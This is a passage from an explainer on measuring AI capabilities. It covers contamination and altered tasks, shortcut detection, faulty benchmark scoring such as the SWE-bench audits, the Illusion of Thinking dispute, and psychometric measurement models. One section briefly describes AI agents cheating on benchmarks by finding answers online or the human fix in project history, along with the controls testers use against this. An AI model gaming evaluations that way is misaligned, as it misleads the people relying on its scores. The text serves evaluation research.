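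Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks. In one, models added two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, so 8 + 1 is written 10. The procedure for adding is the same as in ordinary arithmetic, but far fewer worked examples exist on the web. A model might also fail because it did not understand the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check that asked only for the next whole number after a given one. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4, which the instructions told to reason step by step when adding:

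| Base | Correct additions, no examples | Correct additions, 16 worked examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

The first column suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiarity. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to ten, yet it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use. But in the second column, sixteen worked examples cut the gap between bases 10 and 9 from about 60 percentage points to about 12, so much of the apparent inability came from how the testers had asked. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained. They also found that models and items that did well under ordinary rules tended to do well under altered ones, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

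An altered task can also be inherently harder than the original. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and that adding in base 11 involves an extra digit symbol.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 questions. They then made versions with extra clauses that add steps to the solution, and others with a statement that sounds relevant but isn't. In one question of the second kind, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and on the last day "five of them were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

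| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence that language models match patterns and do not reason formally. The columns differ in how well they support this view. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was high relative to the model's scores on the new ones, as contamination would predict. But the drop was often small, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that it is not statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable. The extra clauses greatly lowered the scores of small models,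 but o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, did as well with two extra clauses as with none.

The irrelevant statement hurt every model, and the drop is too large to be chance, but it may have more than one cause. Pupils learn that every number in a school problem usually matters, and some of the added statements can be read in two ways. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and the models left out the donated items. A tester can check whether the wording is at fault by giving people the same questions.

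Mitchell and Martha Lewis included this control when they altered letter puzzles on which GPT-3 had matched people. The original puzzles ask, for example, what change to "pqrs" corresponds to changing "abc" to "abd". The altered ones used a reordered alphabet or symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse, so the altered puzzles were not just harder for everyone.

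All these results come from models that are two or more generations old. The o1-preview figures already differ a good deal from those of models released months earlier, so anyone making a claim about a 2026 model has to test that model on the altered problems. They should also generate new ones, because the GSM-Symbolic questions are public and may have entered training data. Researchers have made the same kind of changes to stories that test understanding of false beliefs.

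### Right answers for the wrong reason

A system can also succeed on items it has never seen by using a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer but isn't part of the capability. Clever Hans, for example, used the questioner's face. To control for this, researchers can build items where the shortcut and the capability lead to different answers, or ask the system for its reasons as well as its answer.

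Mitchell's group did the second with ConceptARC, a simpler version of the ARC benchmark. Each ConceptARC puzzle concerns a basic idea such as "inside and outside". It shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The group asked o3 and two other reasoning models to state the rule as well as draw the grid. When a model drew the right grid, it stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time. People did so about 90 per cent of the time.

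The models received each grid as text, with a number standing for each colour. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Google's Gemini based its rule on properties of those numbers, which were only labels. A tester could expose this shortcut by changing which number stands for each colour, since that would not affect a solver who sees shapes. The rules the models stated are only indirect evidence of how they worked, but these rules almost always matched the grids the models drew, whether those grids were right or wrong.

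*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to concepts. An exam can test people with few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, which the questions target. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it can pass the exam without grasping the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94 per cent of the time, but often failed to recognise examples or write their own. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then agreed that it did not.

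A definition alone is therefore weak evidence that a model understands a concept, and a tester should also ask the model to use it. But a model may fail to use a concept for reasons other than not understanding it. Language models process text as tokens, not sounds, so they may struggle to find a rhyme even when they know the rhyme scheme. Failure across several formats that make different demands would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't understand the concept.

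### Faulty scoring and cheating

Even if the system's answer is its own work, the score can still be wrong if the marking is wrong. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and writes a change. The change is then marked by running tests that the model cannot see. The project's developers wrote these tests to check one particular human fix.

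OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the audit that led the company to drop the benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details that the description did not mention. In one problem, the tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used another name failed.
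- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra functions. One human fix had solved three separate problems, and the model received a description of only one.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. Auditing failures works well for finding tests that are too strict, but poorly for finding tests that are too lenient, because those produce passes. Finding them requires checking the successes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes such a check in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed changes that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so a rejection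 does not always mean that the test gave a wrong result.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5 could see the human fix, so another model checked whether it had given the answer away. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of a problem and its fix when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI published examples but no rate for each model, so the amount of contamination is unclear.

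A model that can recite a fix might still solve the problem without using its memory. Stronger evidence of memory use came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and a guess at which software version introduced it.

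If the 82 problems the audit found faulty really were impossible, no system without inside knowledge could score above 83.6 per cent. Vals AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 per cent as of 1 September 2026. If that score covers all 500 problems, the model failed at most 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of those may have been possible after all, because a capable model can guess a function's name from a project's conventions. For the rest, the fixes were probably in the model's training data.

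The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility that OpenAI has a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. OpenAI's claims are therefore worth checking, and anyone can look up the faulty tests it names. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

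Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. This time the audit also covered tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers found such tests in 9.4 per cent of tasks, and the review that relied mainly on AI agents found them in 4.1 per cent.

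A system cheats when it gets credit for a task by a method the tester did not allow. An agent with internet access might find the benchmark's answers online, and one working in a copy of a software project might find the human fix in the project's history. Epoch AI blocks network access during its SWE-bench runs and deletes all project history later than the original problem. Such controls block only the methods that testers have anticipated, so testers also need to read records of successful runs. How testers count runs in which a system cheated can also change estimates of how long a task it can complete.

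### Failures caused by the task

Children can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it targets. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that infants under about nine months do not look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Many later psychologists think these infants do know this, but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements. Searching is an auxiliary demand of the test.

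*Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) looks for this effect in language models. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests its knowledge of grammar, but it also requires the model to understand the question and give its judgment in the right form. The alternative is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Some small models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability but did badly when asked for a judgment. Hu and Frank found similar gaps for word prediction and two kinds of reasoning, and the gaps were largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A chart of scores against model size could therefore show an ability appearing suddenly when only the models' skill at answering questions about it has changed.

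Less demanding tests can also give too much credit. A model guessing at random will pick the grammatical sentence from a pair half the time, and a model that reliably gives it the higher probability may still be no use to someone who wants a sentence checked. Comparing probabilities is the better test of grammatical knowledge, provided the two sentences differ only in grammar. But if the claim is about what users will get, the capability includes answering correctly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

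Mitchell's group found a related problem when it gave models the ConceptARC puzzles as images. The models did badly, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and then drew a wrong grid because they had misjudged its dimensions. If only the grid were scored, these cases would count as failures of abstract reasoning.

### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

Testers also make choices that are not part of any test item. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The packages use different instructions and different settings for how random the model's answers are. When Epoch AI tried several combinations on an open OpenAI model, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. At that level, one run on 198 questions has a standard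 error of about 3 percentage points, so two runs of the same test could easily differ by 6 points.

Choices matter much more when the system acts as an agent. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes on the results and decides when to stop. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15 per cent. After Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold, environment and token limits in February 2026, key models scored significantly higher when it ran them again.

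The company that runs the model can also affect the score. Anyone can host an open model, and Epoch AI tested several models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts. Some hosts cut answers off early, returned nothing, or refused requests because too many had arrived. For this experiment, Epoch AI counted such errors as wrong answers if they persisted after three retries, so the scores partly measured the host's reliability. One host did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason, and the model scored the same at all three levels. When changing a setting that should affect the score has no effect, something is probably broken.

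Even the method of connecting to a model can affect its score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test in which another model plays a customer, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and a standard one. Anthropic found that up to 6 per cent of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work on a computer's command line, failed because of computing set-up errors. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system had stopped programs as soon as they exceeded their allotted resources.

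Developers do not always gain from these freedoms. Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores for top models with its own results and found no significant differences. Large differences are more common when the set-up has more components.

The right set-up depends on the claim. Epoch AI suggests giving all models the same scaffold when comparing them. To find out how much a model can do, testers need to use the leading products built around it, even though this makes comparisons harder. In either case, they should separate wrong answers from system errors and report both. Running the test in two or three reasonable set-ups also helps, because a result that reverses when the scaffold changes cannot support a claim about the model alone.

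### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that reason at length before answering. They used puzzles because they could raise the difficulty step by step and because the exact puzzles were less likely than benchmark questions to be in training data. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and getting pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left together.

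The reasoning models beat ordinary ones at moderate difficulty, but their accuracy fell to about zero as the puzzles grew. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had reached a limit in their reasoning. Critics proposed several rival explanations, and Alex Lawsen collected the main ones in a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*.

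**Output limits.** Shojaee and colleagues asked models to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, the 15-disk solution would need over 300,000 tokens, far beyond the models' limits. Some models wrote that they would stop listing moves to save space. Lawsen reported that models did well when he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks.

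**Unsolvable items.** The river puzzles with four or more pairs used a boat that holds three people. With six or more pairs, these puzzles have no solution, so the models scored zero, as any solver would have.

**Accumulated slips.** Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a small error rate per move can look like a collapse in ability even when the model's ability to choose the next move stays the same. By the formula used for multiplication, a model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 would solve 7 disks 88 per cent of the time, 10 disks 36 per cent and 12 disks 2 per cent.

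The second objection invalidates the results for the items it covers. The first invalidates only those for the tallest towers. At ten tokens a move, 10 disks need about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, yet its accuracy had already collapsed at about that height. The test that asks for a program also has a weakness, because a model may have remembered one of the many Tower of Hanoi programs in textbooks.

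The most interesting remaining result is a comparison between two puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it usually went wrong within the first few moves of the three-pair river puzzle, which can be solved in 11. Neither the output limit nor accumulated slips can explain this difference. The model may have seen far fewer river puzzles of that size in training, or choosing a legal move may be harder in that puzzle. A tester could distinguish these explanations by inventing a puzzle with the same structure as the Tower of Hanoi but unfamiliar rules.

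As with long multiplications, the failures at 10 disks count only if the capability is defined to include working for a long time without a mistake. The models were from early 2025, so the dispute is more useful as an example of missing controls than as a guide to what current systems can do. The test's designers could have checked by computer beforehand that every item had a solution and that a full answer fitted within the length limit.

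| Rival explanation | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | New items to the same specification; altered rules; asking the system to recite items | Higher scores on published items; knowledge that the item does not supply |
| Shortcut | Items where the shortcut gives a different answer; asking for the rule or a use of the concept | Right answers with wrong reasons; scores that change with irrelevant details |
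| Faulty scoring | People review a sample of passes and a sample of failures | Working answers marked wrong; scores above what sound items allow |
| Cheating | Block routes to the answer; read records of successful runs | Success without the work the task requires |
| Auxiliary demand | Test the same capability in a less demanding format | The system states the right rule but fails to carry it out |
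| Output limit | Compute the length of a full answer before testing | Answers that stop early; a collapse where length reaches the limit |
| Weak prompting or set-up | Worked examples; several scaffolds and hosts; separate count of system errors | Large gains from a small change; settings that have no effect |
| Unsolvable item | Solve every item by computer or have experts check it | Every system scores zero on the same items |

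## Calculating a capability estimate from the answers

After removing faulty items and checking rival explanations, the tester records the results in a table with a row for each system, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. To estimate capability from this table, the tester needs a measurement model, a set of mathematical assumptions about how capability produces answers. Jo and Wilson argue that nobody can avoid choosing one. Even reporting only the percentage correct assumes that capability is an average and that every item is equally informative about it. Most AI evaluations make these assumptions without stating them.

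### Four measurement models

Averaging comes from classical test theory, whose equation for a single item i is

φᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ

where φᵢ is the observed result, θᵢ is the system's true success rate on that item and εᵢ is the error. Capability is the average of θᵢ over all the items the test could have contained. The errors have to average out to zero and must not depend on how capable the system is. The tester needs no information about the items, so the method is cheap, but an item that every system solves counts as much as one that only the best system solves.

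Item response theory (IRT) treats capability as a hidden quantity that makes success more or less likely. Testing bodies use it for exams such as the GMAT, which chooses each question in the light of the previous answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a system of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The probability is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty and 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher. A fuller version multiplies θ − b by a number a, the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. A third parameter, c, allows for guessing:

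p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, c might be about 0.25. All these versions assume that one ability underlies every answer, though extensions allow several. They also assume that, for a system of a given ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another.

Truong and Koyejo point out that under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about a system's ability, so it doesn't matter which items the system solved. It does matter when items differ in discrimination. Suppose two items both have difficulty 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. System A solves only the first item and system B only the second. Both have an accuracy of 50 per cent, but the most likely ability is +0.86 for A and −0.86 for B. Followers of Georg Rasch, who developed the model, would remove items that do not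 fit it, because they think such items measure something else. Other psychometricians would keep the items and estimate their discriminations.

Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills, each of which a system either has or lacks. A table called a Q-matrix states which skills each item requires. In the version called DINA, a system needs all of them:

p = 1 − s if the system has every required skill, and p = g if it does not

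The chance of a slip is s, and the chance of a lucky guess is g. In the multiplication grid, 213 × 112 requires single-digit products and addition, while 189 × 476 also requires carrying. If s is 0.05 and g is 0.10, a system that can do everything here except carry would solve 95 per cent of problems like 213 × 112 and 10 per cent of problems like 189 × 476. In the version called DINO, any one of the listed skills is enough, which suits problems that can be solved in several ways.

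*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses DINA because mathematics questions with many steps often require several skills at once. Filling in the Q-matrix is the hard part. According to *Curriculum Brain* (2026), having to build it by hand has been the main barrier to using these models widely. In *From Scores to Skills* (2025), a test of language models on finance, experts define the matrix. *SkillEval* (2026) instead had GPT-4o mini list the skills each question needs, then merged similar skills. It used the full lists because a single main skill per question gave the calculation too little information. This reason is statistical and does not show that the questions require those skills. Even with the full lists, 36 of the 100 merged skills had fewer than ten questions.

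A Bayesian network skill model adds links between skills. The tester starts with a probability for each combination of skills and updates it after seeing the answers:

P(skills | answers) ∝ P(skills) × P(answers | skills)

Suppose the tester thinks it 80 per cent likely that a system knows its single-digit products. If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that it can also carry, and if it doesn't, it cannot carry. The system then solves one problem that requires carrying, with the same slip and guess rates as before. The probability that it can carry rises from 0.40 to 0.86. Because carrying depends on knowing the products, the probability that it knows them also rises, from 0.80 to 0.95. Linking skills in this way lets each answer update the estimates for several skills, but a wrong link would spread an error from one estimate to another.

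Psychologists also use models that treat a person's response time as evidence of effort or fluency. Jo and Wilson think these models transfer badly to AI systems, whose response times depend mostly on hardware and network traffic. For systems that decide how long to reason, the amount of computation they use on an item might serve instead.

### The multiplication test with invented data

Suppose a tester gives one system multiplication problems of four lengths, with the same share of carries at each length. The results below are invented.

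| Digits in each number | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

They fit the curve

p = 1 / (1 + exp(1.1(d − 6)))

where d is the number of digits. The 6 is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, and the 1.1 sets how steeply success falls. The curve has the same shape as the one in item response theory, but the tester counted the digits beforehand and did not have to infer difficulty from the answers.

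The plain average is 0.62. If the tester had used only the two- and four-digit problems, the average would have been 0.94 for the same system, but the 50 per cent point would still have been six digits. This is because the logarithm of the odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), falls in a straight line as the number of digits increases. It is 4.4 at two digits and 2.2 at four, so it falls by 1.1 per digit and reaches zero, or even odds, at six digits.

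The two tests are not equally good at finding that point. The table gives approximate 95 per cent margins of error, assuming each test has 800 different problems.

| Problems | Average | 50 per cent point |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at each of 2, 4, 6 and 8 digits | 0.62 ± 0.02 | 6.0 ± 0.2 digits |
| 400 at each of 2 and 4 digits | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 6.0 ± 1.0 digits |

Both averages are precise, but each applies only to its own mixture of problems. The margin of error on the 50 per cent point is five times as wide for the easier test, because the system makes only about five mistakes in 400 two-digit problems and the slope of the curve depends on those few mistakes.

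The wider margin is still too narrow, because it assumes that the curve has the right shape. Another curve passes through the same results at two and four digits:

p = exp(−0.105 (d/4)^3.13)

The tester would see this curve if slips were independent and the number of chances to slip grew a little faster than the cube of the length. It predicts 69 per cent accuracy at six digits and puts the 50 per cent point at 7.3 digits, which is outside the margin. The results at six and eight digits rule this curve out, but a tester who stopped at four digits could not choose between the two.

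The average is more useful for some purposes. A company whose customers multiply only two- and four-digit numbers, in equal proportions, should expect about 94 per cent of the answers to be right, and does not need the 50 per cent point.

### Uncertainty from the questions and from the wording

Testers often give a system the same question several times or in several wordings, and the repeated answers are not independent. Suppose a system answers 100 questions in 20 wordings each and gets half of the 2,000 answers right. If the tester treats all 2,000 answers as independent, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. But if the system either always or never solves a given question, there are only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 5 points. Jo and Wilson use a clustered bootstrap to account for this. The tester randomly draws as many questions as the test contains, allowing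 repeats and keeping all the wordings of each question together, and calculates the average score. The tester repeats this many times, and the middle 95 per cent of the averages is the margin of error. The same resampling works for the skill estimates of a cognitive diagnostic model. In a Bayesian network, the updated probabilities already reflect the uncertainty about each skill.

In item response theory, the standard error of an ability depends on how much information the items provide:

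standard error = 1/√I, where I = Σ a²p(1 − p)

The sum is over the items. The term p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so a problem that the system has a 50 per cent chance of solving is about 21 times as informative as one that it has a 98.8 per cent chance of solving. An adaptive test therefore gives the system the item that is most informative at the current estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. Jo and Wilson stop the test when another item would barely reduce the standard error.

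None of these calculations covers errors that push every answer in the same direction. The four measurement models were all developed for people and treat mistakes as random, while language models can do better or worse because of a question's wording, the settings or the earlier conversation. Jo and Wilson add a term for each of these influences to the equation for averaging. For wording alone, it becomes

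φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where s(xᵢ) is the effect of the particular wording xᵢ. Most benchmarks contain one wording of each question, written by the same few people, so the effect need not average out to zero and the tester cannot separate it from capability. Using many wordings helps, though nobody can be sure that they represent all the natural ways of asking.

Jo and Wilson found that the accuracy of seven small open models on the original wording differed from their average over 20 variations by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. On a task about judging causes, one Qwen model scored higher than a larger one with the original wording but lower when averaged over the variations. For GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2025, accuracy on the original wording differed from the average by at most about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on difficult science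 questions.

### One set of answers under four theories

Jo and Wilson then analysed the answers of the same seven models under all four theories. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They answered questions from eight tasks, four of them from LMEntry, a set of very simple language exercises. These four involved deciding whether a word belongs to a category, putting words in alphabetical order, counting letters and finding rhymes. The other four came from BIG-Bench Hard and involved judging causes, recommending films, checking whether arguments are valid and detecting sarcasm. Jo and Wilson used the 20 variations in every analysis, so the wording could not explain differences between the theories.

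Averaging and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order, but item response theory separated some models that had nearly the same average, and did so with fewer questions. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on the category and sarcasm tasks, but item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on sarcasm because the category questions were harder. In this method, a question is harder if the models in the study failed it more often.

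Jo and Wilson separately report how well the cognitive diagnostic model and the Bayesian network agreed, since both give a score for each skill. The scores mostly matched, but the network's were higher for social reasoning because only the network allowed for world knowledge. Its world-knowledge node was linked to film recommendations, judging causes and social reasoning. The AI models did badly on films and causes but better on sarcasm, which also requires social reasoning. In the network, weak world knowledge could explain this pattern.

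The agreement between the rankings is reassuring for someone who only wants to choose among these models. It gives weaker support to claims about particular skills, because those claims depended on how Jo and Wilson drew the diagram of skills. A researcher could test whether world knowledge belongs in the diagram by giving the models the films' plots and seeing whether their recommendations improve.

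### Difficulty as whatever systems fail

Voudouris and colleagues argue that item response theory, as AI researchers usually apply it, is circular. A program estimates the systems' abilities and the items' difficulties together from the table of answers, so an item is rated difficult because able systems failed it, and a system is rated able because it solved difficult items. The estimates summarise which systems solved which items, but do not show what makes an item hard. Two items with the same estimated difficulty may require quite different skills, and nobody can use the number to write a third item that is equally hard.

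They also object that the estimates depend on which systems took the test. Analysts usually fix the scale by setting the average ability to 0 and the spread to 1. Suppose five systems can multiply numbers of up to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 digits, respectively, half the time. On this scale, the system with the 7-digit limit scores +0.71. If three systems with limits of 10, 11 and 12 digits join the study, its score falls to −0.32, although it multiplies exactly as well as before.

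A defender of item response theory can reply that the example shows only a change of units, like moving from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and that the analyst can undo it by keeping the difficulties of some shared items fixed. If the Rasch model is true, the gap between two systems is the same whichever items and other systems the study includes. Truong and Koyejo treat this property, which physical scientists also want in a thermometer, as the model's main attraction.

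This defence depends on the measurement model being correct. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) describe this independence as an aspiration, and say it fails when, for example, a test needs several abilities and the analyst fits only one. Suppose half the items test arithmetic and half test French. The French items will look hard if most of the systems in the study were trained mainly on code, while the arithmetic items will look hard if most were trained on European languages. Setting a common zero does not fix this, because the items' order of difficulty has changed. Truong and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI than for people, since AI systems differ in design, training data and training method.

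Current studies often give little evidence that the assumptions hold. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that tinyBenchmarks and metabench, two well-known projects that shorten benchmarks with item response theory, did not report how well the measurement model fitted their data. Studies also test few systems, although precise difficulty estimates require many. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tens or hundreds of language models give much less precise estimates than large samples of people. It suggests getting more information from each answer by using the probability that a model gives to the correct option instead of scoring the answer as right or wrong.

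The choice of systems also matters. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and cautions that its difficulty estimates may not hold for the largest models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) accepts that difficulty is relative to the models tested. For benchmarks that do not involve agents, it used 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters and repeated the analysis leaving out one model at a time. Leaving models out is a sensible way to check whether any single model drives the results, but it cannot show what would happen with a new kind of model.

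### Predicting difficulty from measured demands

Voudouris and colleagues do not think item response theory has to be circular. In some working memory tests, people remember a list while dealing with distracting items. When the distractors are the list's own items, theory predicts that the task is harder if they appear in a different order from the list than if they appear in the same order. Researchers therefore know which version should be harder before anyone takes the test, and a measurement model can then estimate how much harder it is.

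The linear logistic test model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer developed, builds this kind of prediction into the Rasch model. Instead of giving every item its own free difficulty, it calculates difficulty from task demands:

bᵢ = η₁qᵢ₁ + η₂qᵢ₂ + … + constant

Each q is the amount of one demand in item i, set by the tester before the test, and each η is the difficulty that one unit of that demand adds. In the multiplication example, only length varies, and each digit adds 1.1. If the tester also varied carries independently of length, carries would have their own η. A value near zero would mean that carries add almost no difficulty for these systems.

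The tester can now predict results for new problems. The system in the example should solve 25 per cent of seven-digit problems, even though no system has tried one. The estimate, "half the time at six digits", is also in a unit that people can understand, and it does not change when other systems join the study. The tester can fit the curve to a single system, as in the example, without a comparison group.

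The weights are still estimated from the answers, and a demand that matters for one system may not matter for another. The original version of the model also treats two items with the same demands as equally hard, so it can't account for anything the theory missed. Later versions add a term for each item to capture the difficulty that the demands don't explain. If those terms are large, the theory has left out something important.

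It is unclear how far this approach extends beyond tasks like arithmetic. Truong and colleagues report that researchers used features of the text to predict how difficult reading comprehension questions would be for American pupils in grades 3 to 8. The predictions correlated 0.77 with difficulties estimated from pupils' answers, accounting for about 59 per cent of the variation. Truong and colleagues consider the method untested for multi-step reasoning, open-ended writing and interactive tasks, which matter most to developers of AI agents. Choosing good demands for such tasks is harder than fitting the equation.

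### Where item response theory works without a theory of difficulty

The circularity objection matters most when someone treats the estimated ability as a capability, and less when the aim is to predict a benchmark score from fewer items. Truong and colleagues describe a study of 22 benchmarks and 172 language models in which an adaptive test came within 2 per cent of the accuracy on the full benchmark using between 1 and 18 per cent of the items. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, about 31 well-chosen items were enough for a reliability of 0.95. The short test has all the faults of the full benchmark, but someone who already trusts the full benchmark can avoid running most of its items.

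The same statistics can find faulty items. If all the answers depend on a single ability, systems that do well overall should do better on each item, so an item that strong systems fail and weak systems pass is suspicious. Truong and Koyejo describe a search of nine benchmarks for items whose results disagreed with the rest. In the most successful case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were faulty. Some had wrong answer keys, and one marking rule rejected "$7.00" when the key was "7".

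Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8 per cent of GSM8K's items contain such errors. They found that removing these items raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 80.9 to 94.6 per cent and moved it from ninth to second place among 11 models. Removing items alone cannot explain that rise in accuracy, because a model that gets 94.6 per cent of the remaining 91.2 per cent of items right must have scored at least 86 per cent on the full set. Either someone also corrected the marking or one of the figures is wrong, so the change in rank is weaker evidence than the confirmed faults.

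### Choosing a measurement model

The choice depends on the claim and on what the tester knows about the items.

| Claim | Suitable analysis | What the tester has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The system will do about as well on more questions of this mixture | Average with a clustered bootstrap | A fair sample of the questions |
| System P is better than system Q, though they took different items | Item response theory | Items calibrated on many systems, and evidence that the model fits |
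| The system succeeds up to a certain difficulty | Curve or linear logistic test model | Demands measured before the test |
| The system lacks a particular skill | Cognitive diagnostic model | A defensible Q-matrix |
| The system lacks a skill that others depend on | Bayesian network | A defensible diagram of the links |

The richer analyses give more information about a system but need more assumptions, and Jo and Wilson do not consider any of them best in general. They ask evaluators to publish an Evaluation Card, a short, four-entry statement of the decisions behind a score. The last column shows how a tester might fill in the card for multiplication.

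| Entry | What it records | In the multiplication test |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of capability | What a higher score should mean | The system succeeds half the time on longer numbers |
| Task structure | Whether the items have a known structure, and what kind | One ability; every extra digit adds the same difficulty when the share of carries stays fixed |
| Sources of systematic variation | What the tester averaged over and what stayed fixed | Averaged over several wordings; same model version and settings, no code tool |
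| Robustness checks | Whether the conclusion survives another plausible theory | Fit the curve based on independent slips as well, and compare the 50 per cent points |

The entry for variation shows a limit of the multiplication grid. Its items all use the same sentence, so the estimate depends on that wording. The tester can rerun the whole grid with other wordings, using one wording per run, and average the results.

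If the robustness check gives a different answer, Jo and Wilson want the difference noted on the card with a possible reason. A tester with results only for two- and four-digit numbers would have to report that one curve puts the 50 per cent point at 6.0 digits and the other at 7.3, and that testing six-digit problems would show which estimate is closer.

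## Testing the measure against the theory

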